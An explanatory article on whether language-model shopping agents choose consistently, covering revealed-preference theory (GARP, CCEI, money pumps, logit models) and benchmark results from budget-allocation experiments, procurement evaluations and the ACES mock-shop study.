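# Economic Rationality and Preference Stability of Language-Model Agents That Make Purchases

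## What economic rationality means for an agent that buys

A buying agent is a language model that selects a good or service for a user and, in some products, pays for it. Suppose a user asks one for a hotel room in Lisbon at under €200 a night. Three rooms qualify: one at €120 with a guest rating of 4.0 out of 5, one at €150 rated 4.6, and one at €195 rated 4.7. The user hasn't said how much a better rating is worth, so the request doesn't determine which of the three is best. The agent books one anyway, and its choice depends on its own weighting of price and rating.

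In the standard economic account, a buyer has a utility function, a numerical ranking of options, and takes the affordable option with the highest number. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether language models choose this way. If a model's choices fit a stable utility function, a user or regulator can measure the function, predict what the agent will buy, and raise any objections. If they don't, the agent may choose a €120 room today and a €195 room tomorrow from the same list, or switch when the site lists the rooms in a different order.

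### What buying agents can do in late 2026

Most of the services now running require the user to approve the purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, at first for US subscribers to its Pro plan and through "dots", its always-on agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent pays without access to the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint, as Steele (2026) describes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. OpenAI expects users to give agents more authority later, within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Instructions like the Lisbon one are already used to promote these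 services. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* gives the example of telling ChatGPT to find wireless headphones under 150 dollars.

OpenAI has ended Instant Checkout, its earlier attempt to let people buy inside the chat. It launched the feature in autumn 2025 and soon changed course, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through it. Albu (2026) reported in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that Walmart pulled out after finding that shoppers using it completed purchases at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site. By November 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* described Instant Checkout in the past tense.

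Google's Universal Cart, which collects items from several retailers, has been live in Search and the Gemini app in the US since 15 October 2026 (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*). Google takes the payment itself, according to *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026).

Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, goes furthest towards buying unsupervised. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported in May that the assistant could buy a product automatically at a target price. Amazon still listed the feature at the end of October, with purchases charged to the customer's default payment method. But the customer has already chosen the product, so the agent has almost nothing left to decide. With another feature, Scheduled Actions, a customer can ask the assistant to pick healthy children's snacks every month, but the customer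 still checks out. None of these services yet lets an agent choose a product freely and then pay for it without anyone reviewing the payment.

Agents also need shops to give them access. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's general-purpose agent, in September 2026. A month later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great", though more than 400 million customers had used Amazon's own assistant within a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). According to Jadeja (2026), in *Amazon Is in Talks to Let Meta's AI Shop Its Site*, Amazon was in talks by 30 November to admit Meta's agent, and Walmart had already agreed to do so.

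### Whose preferences

People use the phrase "the agent's preferences" for three different things, and much confusion about the experiments comes from sliding between them.

The agent should serve the user's preferences, but it cannot see them. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) treat the relation between user and agent as a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a decision to another who has different information and perhaps different aims. The agent infers what the user wants from the prompt, earlier conversations, past purchases, and any information it has about the user's age or income.

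The model also has default preferences, which are the weights it puts on price, quality and other attributes when the user has not specified them. These almost entirely determine the choice in the Lisbon booking. They result from training, so a developer's decisions shape them, usually without anyone having decided how much more the model should pay for an extra rating point.

A model can also imitate a human consumer. Researchers instruct it to act as, say, a retired teacher on a small pension, and use its answers in place of survey responses. The imitation succeeds if it matches what such people do, including their mistakes. If retired teachers tend to pick whatever a site lists first, a good imitation does too, but an agent buying for a user would serve that user badly by doing the same.

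Experiments can mix a model's default preferences with its impression of a person. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo that it was "a human decision maker" and should look for the solutions it liked most. The choices partly reflect both, and the design can't separate the two. This isn't a problem when testing whether the choices are consistent, but it matters when using the estimated tastes to predict how the model would spend a customer's money.

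### Utility, budgets and contradictions

Write $x$ for a bundle of goods (how much of each the buyer takes), $p$ for their prices and $m$ for the money available. The cost of the bundle, $p\cdot x$, is each quantity times its price, added up. A utility-maximising buyer solves

$$\max_x\; U(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot x\le m ,$$

where the inequality is the budget constraint. For this purpose the numbers that $U$ assigns have no meaning beyond their order. If one bundle scores 10 and another 5, the buyer prefers the one with 10, and scores of 1,000 and 5 would describe the same buyer.

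A buyer with a utility function must have transitive preferences, because utilities are numbers and can be ranked. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. Suppose an agent preferred the €120 room to the €150 one, the €150 room to the €195 one, and the €195 room to the €120 one. No utility function could represent those preferences, because the €120 room would need a higher utility than itself.

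Nobody can look inside a buyer and read off $U$. Economists work backwards from purchases instead, a method they call revealed preference: if a buyer chose one bundle when another was affordable, the buyer must like the chosen one at least as much. Suppose there are several purchases, numbered, with bundle $x^i$ bought at prices $p^i$. Then

- $x^i \,R_0\, x^j$ when $p^i\cdot x^i \ge p^i\cdot x^j$: bundle $j$ was affordable and the buyer took $i$;
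- $x^i \,P_0\, x^j$ when $p^i\cdot x^i > p^i\cdot x^j$: bundle $j$ would even have left money over, so the preference for $i$ is strict;
- $x^i \,R\, x^j$ when a chain of $R_0$ links leads from $i$ to $j$, perhaps through other purchases.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is the condition that no such chain doubles back on itself with a strict link:

$$\text{if } x^i \,R\, x^j,\ \text{then not } x^j \,P_0\, x^i .$$

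A rational buyer may be indifferent between two bundles and choose one on Monday and the other on Friday, as long as the buyer did not pass up a strictly cheaper bundle on either day that the other day's choice revealed to be at least as good as the one chosen.

Afriat's theorem (1967) connects this condition to utility. As Chen and colleagues state it, a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function can account for a set of budget choices if and only if the choices satisfy GARP. (Strictly increasing means that more is better. Concave means, roughly, that the buyer likes mixtures at least as much as extremes.) A researcher can therefore test whether any such function fits a buyer's choices without guessing a formula for $U$.

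The test can still detect inconsistency only if it covers enough purchases. A single purchase can't reveal any, and neither can two purchases if everything affordable in one was also affordable in the other with money left over. The common laboratory task, which Chen and colleagues used, therefore has 25 rounds. In each round, the subject divides 100 points between two goods at new random prices, so that the sets of affordable bundles repeatedly overlap. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were largely consistent, more so than those of human subjects.

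### A worked contradiction and what it costs

An agent has 100 to spend on two goods, on two occasions.

| Purchase | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (20, 40) | 20 + 80 = 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (40, 20) | 80 + 20 = 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 |

On the first occasion, the agent bought (20, 40) when it could have bought (40, 20) and had 20 left over, so (20, 40) must have the higher utility. On the second, it bought (40, 20) when it could have bought (20, 40) and had 20 left over, so (40, 20) must have the higher utility. No utility function can satisfy both conditions, so the choices violate GARP.

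The agent bought large amounts of whichever good was expensive that day. A shopper who misread "2 per unit" as "2 units for 1" would do the same, so this kind of contradiction may come from a misread price rather than an unusual preference.

GARP is pass or fail, and researchers want to know how bad a failure is. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. Shrink every budget to a fraction $e$ of its true size, so that a choice counts as evidence only against bundles that were cheaper by a clear margin, and find the largest $e$ at which the contradictions vanish. In symbols, it is the largest $e$ between 0 and 1 for which some well-behaved $U$ satisfies

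$$U(x^i)\ge U(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } p^i\cdot x\le e\,(p^i\cdot x^i)$$

for every purchase $i$. In the example $e$ is 0.8. With budgets of 80, each rejected bundle is only just affordable, the strict preference weakens to "at least as good as", and the two bundles can tie. One utility function that does the job is $U(a,b)=\min(a+2b,\;2a+b)$, which gives both bundles a score of 80 and gives nothing in either shrunken budget a higher one. Raise $e$ to 0.81 and each rejected bundle leaves a little change, which could have bought more of both goods, so the contradiction is back.

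A CCEI of 0.8 means, loosely, that the agent could have reached its own utility targets with up to 20% less money. At the two price pairs above, even the worst possible buyer, who always spends everything on the more expensive good, scores 0.5. So a CCEI is informative only when compared with what a careless or random buyer would score on the same budgets. The index is also determined by the worst contradiction, so one mistake in 25 rounds can lower it as much as a habitual mistake would.

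A trader can exploit the contradiction through what economists call a money pump. Suppose the trader has (20, 40) in stock and sells to the agent at market prices.

1. At prices (1, 2) the trader sells the agent (20, 40) for 100 and restocks with (40, 20), which costs 80 on the market.
2. At prices (2, 1) the trader sells the agent (40, 20) for 100 and restocks with (20, 40), again for 80.

The trader ends with the stock it began with, and 40 in cash. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, open with the same pattern at a twentieth of the size. In general the trader delivers the bundles in the order the buyer wants them and acquires them in a cheaper order $\sigma$, for a profit of

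$$\sum_t p^t\cdot\left(x^t-x^{\sigma(t)}\right).$$

The money pump index is the profit divided by what the buyer spent, here 40/200, or 0.2. It equals one minus the CCEI only because the two purchases mirror each other. The pump index adds up the losses around a cycle, while the CCEI depends on the link that breaks first as the budgets shrink. With more goods and purchases, there can be many cycles of different severity. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example of a buyer with three goods and three purchases who has three cycles, costing 25%, 12.5% and 20% of the money spent in them. Among 25 purchases there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, so Kader estimates the average across cycles by sampling.

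Only an attentive trader could collect that 40, but the agent's user has lost it even if no trader does, because buying the same two bundles on the opposite days would have cost 160 instead of 200. Lanier and colleagues prove that over a long run, a trader who knows only how often each set of prices and each bundle comes up earns as much per period as one who foresees the exact sequence. A seller could learn a widely used model's buying habits by running it on made-up shopping lists, which no shop can do with a human customer.

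A buyer can satisfy GARP and still be vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose someone buys two bottles of olive oil at €2 each in a week when they have plenty of money, and one bottle at €1 in a week when money is short. These purchases satisfy GARP because the buyer could not afford two bottles in the second week. But they paid €5 for three bottles that would have cost €4 if they had bought one in the first week and two in the second, and a trader could keep the difference. Lanier and colleagues show that a buyer is immune to money pumps if and only if they meet a stricter standard, maximising $U(x)-p\cdot x$, or value minus price. Such a buyer has a fixed willingness to pay, which is the amount of money a chooser would give up for an item or for an improvement in one attribute.

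All of these tests pool a buyer's purchases and check whether a single utility function could explain them. This assumes preference stability, meaning that the same choices or valuations recur across repetitions, wordings, formats and model versions. Coherence on one occasion doesn't guarantee stability. If a developer had updated the model between the two purchases in the table, each version might have its own utility function, and the contradiction would be between versions rather than within one, but the user would still have paid the same amount.

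### Noisy choices and the logit model

A language model may give different answers to the same question. Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, and some comes from small changes in the prompt. Most models and most people would fail a test that required them to make the same choice every time.

Economists handle this by splitting utility in two, $U=V+\varepsilon$, as Reusens and colleagues set out. $V$ is the part that depends systematically on attributes such as price and rating. $\varepsilon$ is everything else, treated as random. If the random parts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), independently for each option, the result is the logit choice model, in which the chance of choosing B over A is

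$$P(B)=\frac{e^{V_B}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_B-V_A)}} .$$

Suppose an agent is choosing between the two cheaper Lisbon rooms and values each at $V=-0.02\times\text{price}+1.5\times\text{rating}$. Room A costs €120 and is rated 4.0, so its value is 3.6. Room B costs €150 and is rated 4.6, so its value is 3.9. The 0.3 difference gives room B a 57% chance of being chosen.

To estimate these weights, researchers show a model many pairs of options, record how often it chooses each, and find the weights that best fit those frequencies. Dividing the rating weight by the price weight gives the model's willingness to pay. Here, 1.5 divided by 0.02 is €75 for a full rating point, or €45 for the 0.6 points between these rooms. Room B costs only €30 more, so it is €15 ahead, and €15 times 0.02 gives the same gap of 0.3 as before. PriceBench, a hotel-booking test of 28 models, measures what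 models pay for quality.

Multiplying both weights by ten raises the gap to 3, and the agent then books room B 95% of the time, but a rating point is still worth €75. The two agents have the same tastes and differ only in how noisy their choices are, so noise is not by itself irrational. The original agent, which is noisier, errs mostly when the loss is small. It takes room A 43% of the time, which it values at €15 less than room B, but it would almost never take a room that was €200 worse. If $\varepsilon$ represents something the researcher left out, such as the photographs, choosing room A may not be a mistake at all. Noise can still produce GARP violations when budgets cross, so a CCEI slightly below 1 is weak evidence of anything beyond noise.

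A bias, by contrast, doesn't average out. Suppose the agent adds 0.4 to the score of whichever room the site lists first. When room A is first, its score rises to 4.0 and the agent chooses it 52% of the time; when room B is first, the agent chooses B 67% of the time. This is a position effect, a change in how often an option is chosen that comes only from where it is listed. Dividing 0.4 by 0.02 gives the effect's value in money, €20, so the agent is in effect willing to spend €20 more of its user's money on a room because it is listed first. Repeating the question in one fixed order would not reveal this effect, so the experimenter has to shuffle the list.

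The logit model assumes that the odds between two options depend only on those two. Adding the third Lisbon room, which scores 3.15 on the same weights, should therefore reduce the shares of A and B by the same proportion. The shares become 33% for A, 45% for B and 21% for the third room, and the odds of B against A don't change. If an extra option does change those odds, a simple logit with fixed weights is the wrong description of the chooser, whatever weights the software reports.

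### Consistent, and no use to the user

An agent that always books the most expensive room under the cap can rank any list, never ranks options in a circle, and gives the same answer each time. As long as the same hotel stays the most expensive, its bookings satisfy GARP with a CCEI of 1. (If two hotels kept swapping prices, it would fail the test for the same reason as the agent in the table.) In the food version of Chen and colleagues' task, where the two goods are meat and tomatoes, an agent that spends all 100 points on meat in every round also gets a perfect score, even if it is shopping for a vegetarian.

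The tests compare an agent's choices only with its other choices. Judging whether the agent serves a user requires that user's utility function, which shows how much the user loses by the agent's pick. Suppose the user in Lisbon would pay at most €20 for each extra rating point. After subtracting price, the €120 room is then worth €18 more to the user than the €150 room and €61 more than the €195 room. The agent with the perfect CCEI picks the €195 room and so costs this user €61 a night. An agent that tossed a coin between the two cheaper rooms would fail any test of preference stability but cost the user an average of €9 a night.

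## Dividing a budget between goods: the GPT-3.5 experiment and its successors

In 2023, Chen and colleagues became the first to apply the revealed-preference test to a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The model is long out of date, but later researchers reused the experiment's design. Its best-known result, a near-perfect consistency score, held only when the choices were presented in one particular format.

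### 10,000 decisions by one model

GPT-3.5-Turbo divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds, and each run of 25 rounds yielded one CCEI. It did this in four tasks, each with a different pair of goods. The risk task used two securities, only one of which would pay out; the time task used money today and money in a month; the social task used money for the decision maker and money for a stranger; and the food task used meat and tomatoes. The model completed 100 runs of each task, making 10,000 decisions in total. The researchers also asked it three comprehension questions 25 times each, and it always answered correctly.

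For comparison, 347 people from a representative US sample did the same tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the standard format or one of two altered formats, and also tested the model on both altered formats.

| Task | People, standard format | GPT-3.5-Turbo, standard format | GPT-3.5-Turbo, price per unit | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
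| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

*Average CCEI in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.*

In the standard format, the model outperformed the human subjects in all four tasks. Between 81 and 95 of every 100 runs contained no GARP violations. Earlier experiments with people produced an average CCEI of 0.918.

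Chen and colleagues simulated buyers who pick a random point on each budget line, a check that the economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. Of these random buyers, 99.9% contradicted themselves, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did not pass by luck. It also did not pass by buying the same thing every time. When a good became relatively more expensive, the model bought relatively less of it, with rank correlations between relative price and relative quantity of −0.951 to −0.992. The correlations for people were weaker, from −0.673 to −0.826.

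The model might still have been doing something much simpler than weighing goods. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to each task, with one parameter for the weight on one of the two goods and another for curvature, which governs how readily the buyer swaps one good for the other as prices change. The model's weights were all between 0.501 and 0.512 and its curvatures between 0.466 and 0.520, so it treated a gamble, a savings decision, a gift to a stranger and a bag of groceries as nearly the same problem. People's choices differed more between tasks. They put a weight of 0.735 on their own payment in the social task, and their curvature ranged from 0.330 to 0.981.

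Splitting the points in proportion to the quoted exchange rates would produce almost exactly the model's numbers. If a point buys 2 units of meat or 3 of tomatoes, this rule puts 40 points on meat and 60 on tomatoes. A buyer who maximises $\sqrt{\text{meat}}+\sqrt{\text{tomatoes}}$, a function with a weight of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.5, makes the same choice at every pair of prices. An agent could follow the rule without knowing anything about the goods and would get a CCEI of 1, though the estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5-Turbo followed it.

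### Prices per unit and lists of options

Chen and colleagues quoted prices as "1 point = X units" in the standard format and as "Y points = 1 unit" in one of the altered formats. The affordable bundles were the same in both, so a buyer with a stable utility function would have made the same choices.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's average CCEI fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. The drop was largest in the social task, where 88 of 100 runs scored below 0.9. The model also largely stopped responding to prices. The rank correlation shrank to −0.053 for risk and −0.116 for time. In the social task it became positive, at 0.267, so the model tended to buy relatively more of a good when its relative price rose.

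The other change kept the original price wording but replaced the free choice of amounts with a list of 11 bundles from the budget line. Average CCEI fell to between 0.780 and 0.908, and the model picked many more bundles containing only one of the two goods. A short list can itself cause some violations, because the buyer's preferred bundle may not be on it. But people's scores fell by less when they chose from the same kind of list, and people also handled the new price wording better. All eight of the model's averages in the altered formats are below the 0.918 from earlier human experiments, although this comparison is rough because those experiments used different budgets.

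Chen and colleagues conjecture that a model facing an unfamiliar way of stating prices may fall back on the midpoint because phrases such as "50-50 split" and "equal split" are common in text about dividing things up. They also suggest that text presenting a list of options may make "all or nothing" more prominent, leading the model to take the first or last option.

This explains the flat response to prices and the one-good bundles, but not fully the contradictions. A buyer who spends 50 points on each good in every round satisfies GARP, and so does one who always takes the first option and therefore buys only meat. The model's CCEI must have fallen because it switched between habits, or between the two ends of the list, in ways that had little to do with prices.

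Shops normally quote prices per unit, and they sell a list of products rather than any mixture a customer can name. Both of the formats that hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo are therefore closer to shopping than the one in which it excelled. If the conjecture about lists is right, the problem is more than inconsistency. When an agent falls back on the first or last option, the seller or platform that orders an online shop's list can influence what it buys.

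### Newer models on the same task

Two of the four original researchers, Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong, joined a team that repeated the risk and social tasks two years later. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested two large models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each model 100 times in each condition, normally giving it one round at a time with the earlier rounds still in the conversation. They also tried putting all 25 rounds in a single prompt and, separately, replacing free answers with a list of 21 options.

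| Model | Standard format | All rounds in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

*Average CCEI, risk task / social task, from Wang and colleagues.*

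Choosing from a list of options, which had sharply lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores, made no significant difference to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. It still lowered the small models' scores, as did answering all the rounds at once. A company that runs its buying agent on a small model to save money therefore can't assume that the large models' scores apply. The main results don't test the price-per-unit wording, the other change that GPT-3.5-Turbo handled badly, so they don't show whether larger models handle it better.

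A model can also be coherent within a format and still have different preferences across formats. Wang and colleagues had the four models play games about sharing money, contributing to a common fund and taking risks. Switching from free answers to a list of 21 options significantly changed the average choice in 11 of 20 comparisons. The CCEI of a single run can't reveal this instability, because every round uses the same format.

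The evidence on assigned roles conflicts. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini the budget task under different job descriptions. Its average CCEI was 0.916 with a basic role, 0.298 as an economist and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialisation damages economic rationality. If so, that would matter for shopping, since developers routinely assign roles to agents.

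The numbers are hard to believe, though. If Wen's count of violations refers to runs, 88 of the biotechnology expert's 100 runs violated GARP. The 12 clean runs, with a CCEI of 1 each, would then contribute 0.12 to the average of 0.127, and the other 88 would average less than 0.01. No buyer can score that low unless some price changes more than a hundredfold between rounds, so an error in recording or scoring the answers is a more likely explanation. Wen's table also lists an average of 0.873 for the original GPT-3.5 experiment, but Chen and colleagues reported 0.997 to 0.999 in the standard format. Even the basic agent violated GARP in 99 of 100 runs, by the same count.

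Wang and colleagues tested 14 personas, including occupations with descriptions of their typical duties, on all four of their models, and none significantly changed CCEI in either task. Chen and colleagues had likewise found no effect when they told GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as, for example, an elderly person or a young child. Neither study used o1-mini, so they don't directly refute Wen, but they are much better evidence about roles in general. Personas did change what the models chose in 36% of comparisons in the games, so a role can change an agent's tastes without changing how coherent its choices are.

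### How much a perfect score proves

By mid-2025, large models were scoring 1.000 on this task, so it could no longer separate good buyers from bad ones. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, accepts that the original experiment had enough power for its purpose but notes that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Economists keep experiments short because human subjects get tired and cost money. A language model can answer thousands of budget questions cheaply, so researchers could make the test much harder.

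The number of goods affects which inconsistencies the test can detect. With two goods, any contradictory cycle in a set of budget choices includes two purchases that contradict each other, a result that Chen and colleagues trace to a 1958 paper by Hugh Rose. A two-good test therefore can't catch a buyer whose purchases are consistent in every pair but form a contradictory cycle together, which is possible with three goods.

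| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of cocoa | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 tea |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 coffee |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 cocoa |

In week 1 the agent bought tea when it could have bought 10 packets of coffee for 80. In week 2 it bought coffee when it could have bought 10 packets of cocoa for 80, and in week 3 it bought cocoa when it could have bought 10 packets of tea for 80. It therefore prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Any two of the weeks are compatible, however. In week 2, for instance, the tea would have cost 120, so buying coffee then is consistent with preferring tea. The CCEI is 0.8 for all three weeks together but 1 for any two of them. A supermarket sells thousands of products, so a great many circles like this one are possible.

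The Bronars check is also limited because it rules out only random choice, not mechanical rules such as copying the ratio of the exchange rates. Varying the goods while keeping the prices fixed would be more informative, because a sensible shopper's answers should change when, for example, motor oil replaces tomatoes.

A higher CCEI does not always indicate more stable preferences. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives an example in which a consumer with less stable preferences scores higher than a more stable one. With randomly drawn prices, the probability of this happening in the example can come arbitrarily close to three in four. Andrews adds that CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle would have cost exactly the whole budget. Such ties are extremely rare with randomly drawn prices, but a shop's round prices can easily produce them.

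A newer test uses real products and far more choice sets. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose from 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. The test allows for noise by checking whether a buyer who chooses from randomly drawn rankings could reproduce how often the model picked each watch. This buyer has a fixed set of rankings of the 18 watches, draws one at random each time, and takes the highest-ranked watch on the menu. The set can contain any rankings, drawn with any odds, and the logit choice model describes one buyer of this type. Such a buyer can be very erratic, but adding a watch to the menu can never make it choose one of the others more often.

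Neither model passed the consistency test. On a distance scale where zero is a perfect fit, the 95% confidence interval was 11.9 to 14.8 for GPT-6 Luna and 5.5 to 9.0 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The distances don't translate into money, so users can't work out from them how much the inconsistency would cost. But they show that models released long after GPT-4o can still fail a consistency test when there are many menus and the products are realistic.

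### Finding the best purchase for a stated goal

All these tests let the model want whatever it likes. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, instead give it a goal to meet within a budget, in a procurement task. The agent buys equipment for a workplace and tries to support as many workers as possible. If it buys $z_j$ units of product $j$, the number of workers supported is

$$f(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_{j\in A_i} e_j z_j\Big)^{1/k},$$

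where $A_1,\dots,A_k$ are categories of product and $e_j$ is the effectiveness of product $j$. Products in the same category substitute for each other, while different categories complement each other. Take two categories, desks and chairs, and 20 units of effectiveness to spread between them. A split of 10 and 10 supports $\sqrt{10\times 10}=10$ workers, a split of 16 and 4 supports 8, and 20 desks without chairs support nobody.

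The agent knows its budget and the prices, but not the effectiveness scores. It must buy through the seller's deals, many of which bundle several products, and some of which carry a minimum order or an upfront fee. In each of 100 rounds, the agent proposes a purchase plan and learns how many workers the plan would support, or that the plan exceeds the budget. The conversation restarts after every round, but the agent can look up its past results and its own notes. Its score is the number of workers supported by its best plan, as a percentage of the optimum, which the researchers compute with optimisation software.

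Each of the three difficulty levels has 12 randomly generated problems. The basic level has 12 products in 3 categories, the medium level 30 in 5, and the hard level 100 in 10. The latest scores, from the February 2026 version, cover models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

| Model | Basic | Medium | Hard | Hard problems solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 38.4 | 9.0 | 0 of 12 |
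| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 37.9 | 35.5 | 0 of 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.8 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 0 of 12 |
| o4-mini | 96.4 | 77.7 | 60.9 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4 | 61.7 | 49.0 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 75.6 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 8 of 12 |

*Procurement scores from Fish and colleagues; 100 is the optimum.*

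GPT-4o shows the clearest contrast between consistency and optimisation. In Wang and colleagues' study, it was perfectly consistent when dividing points between two risky accounts. Fish and colleagues tested the same November 2024 release on hard procurement problems, where its best plan in 100 attempts supported only 9% of the workers that the money could have supported. Its CCEI would therefore have been a poor reason for a company to choose it as a purchasing agent.

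Agents scored low because they struggled both to fit good deals into the budget and to learn which products were effective. Models with built-in step-by-step reasoning (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) were better at budgeting. More of their plans were affordable, and those plans used more of the money. To see how these four learned about the products, Fish and colleagues read the notes the models wrote between rounds. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often made small adjustments to an existing plan. Gemini 3 Pro Preview more often exchanged many units of one item for many of another, which can help an agent find a better plan when no small change would improve its current one. Newer reasoning models also tried more distinct plans, but models that tried more plans did not reliably score higher.

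Scores on the hard level rose by about 41 points a year across these releases, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview is close to the maximum. Some language models can therefore optimise a purchase, but this task is easier than shopping in several ways. The agent knows exactly what counts as success, gets free and accurate feedback, and keeps only the best of its 100 plans. Someone who sends an agent to buy a washing machine gets only one machine, and probably hasn't written down a formula for judging it.

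Agents still handle budgets poorly when they have to judge whether spending more is worthwhile. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gives agents a budget for looking things up rather than for goods, with cheap sources and an expensive "deep research" tool. On 115 questions that needed the expensive tool, GPT-5.4 used it 0 times with a tight budget, once with a medium one and 3 times with a loose one, although the two larger budgets would have covered the cost. A Gemini model instead overspent when its budget was loose. On 72 questions that the cheap sources could answer, it bought deep research in 1.4% of cases with either a tight or a medium budget and in 19.4% with a loose one.

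Skill at optimising doesn't guarantee stable preferences either. Fish and colleagues also asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later, and worked out the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. GPT-5's rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.4% whether the wait was a month or five years. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best buyer in the procurement task, applied a rate of 24.8% to a one-month wait and 9.0% to a five-year wait. At those rates, $100 now was worth about the same as $102 in a month or $157 in five years. Had the one-month rate applied throughout, the five-year figure would have been about $346. A fixed premium for any delay, however short, could explain part of the gap, and the researchers suggest something similar. Even so, the model's advice on whether to pay extra for a more durable appliance could depend heavily on how far ahead the savings were.

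## Choosing among eight products on a mock shopping page: ACES

In the budget tasks, a model received two prices and chose two quantities. On an online shopping page, it sees photographs, titles, star ratings, review counts and badges, and the shop decides the order in which products appear. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), a mock shop built to measure how much each of these factors affects a model's choice.

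In each trial, an agent that can read both images and text opens the shop, searches for a type of product and gets a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. The researchers took the listings from Amazon, in eight categories ranging from toilet paper and toothpaste to washing machines. In the prompt, they tell the agent that the user hasn't specified any requirements and that it should judge what would suit "a typical person". The choices therefore reveal the model's default preferences, perhaps mixed with its idea of what typical people want.

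The researchers control the shop, so they can change one thing at a time. In the simplest version, they only shuffled the positions of the eight products, 1,000 times per category. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. The staplers from Amazon Basics and Arrow never sold.

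### When one option is plainly best

Some choices have a right answer whatever the user's tastes. If eight listings are identical except that one is cheaper or has a higher rating, that listing dominates the others, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Allouah and colleagues gave seven models pages of this kind without telling them which attribute to look at.

| Model | One price 1% lower | One price 10% lower | One rating 0.1 higher |
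|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Share of trials in which the model failed to pick the dominant listing, from Allouah and colleagues.*

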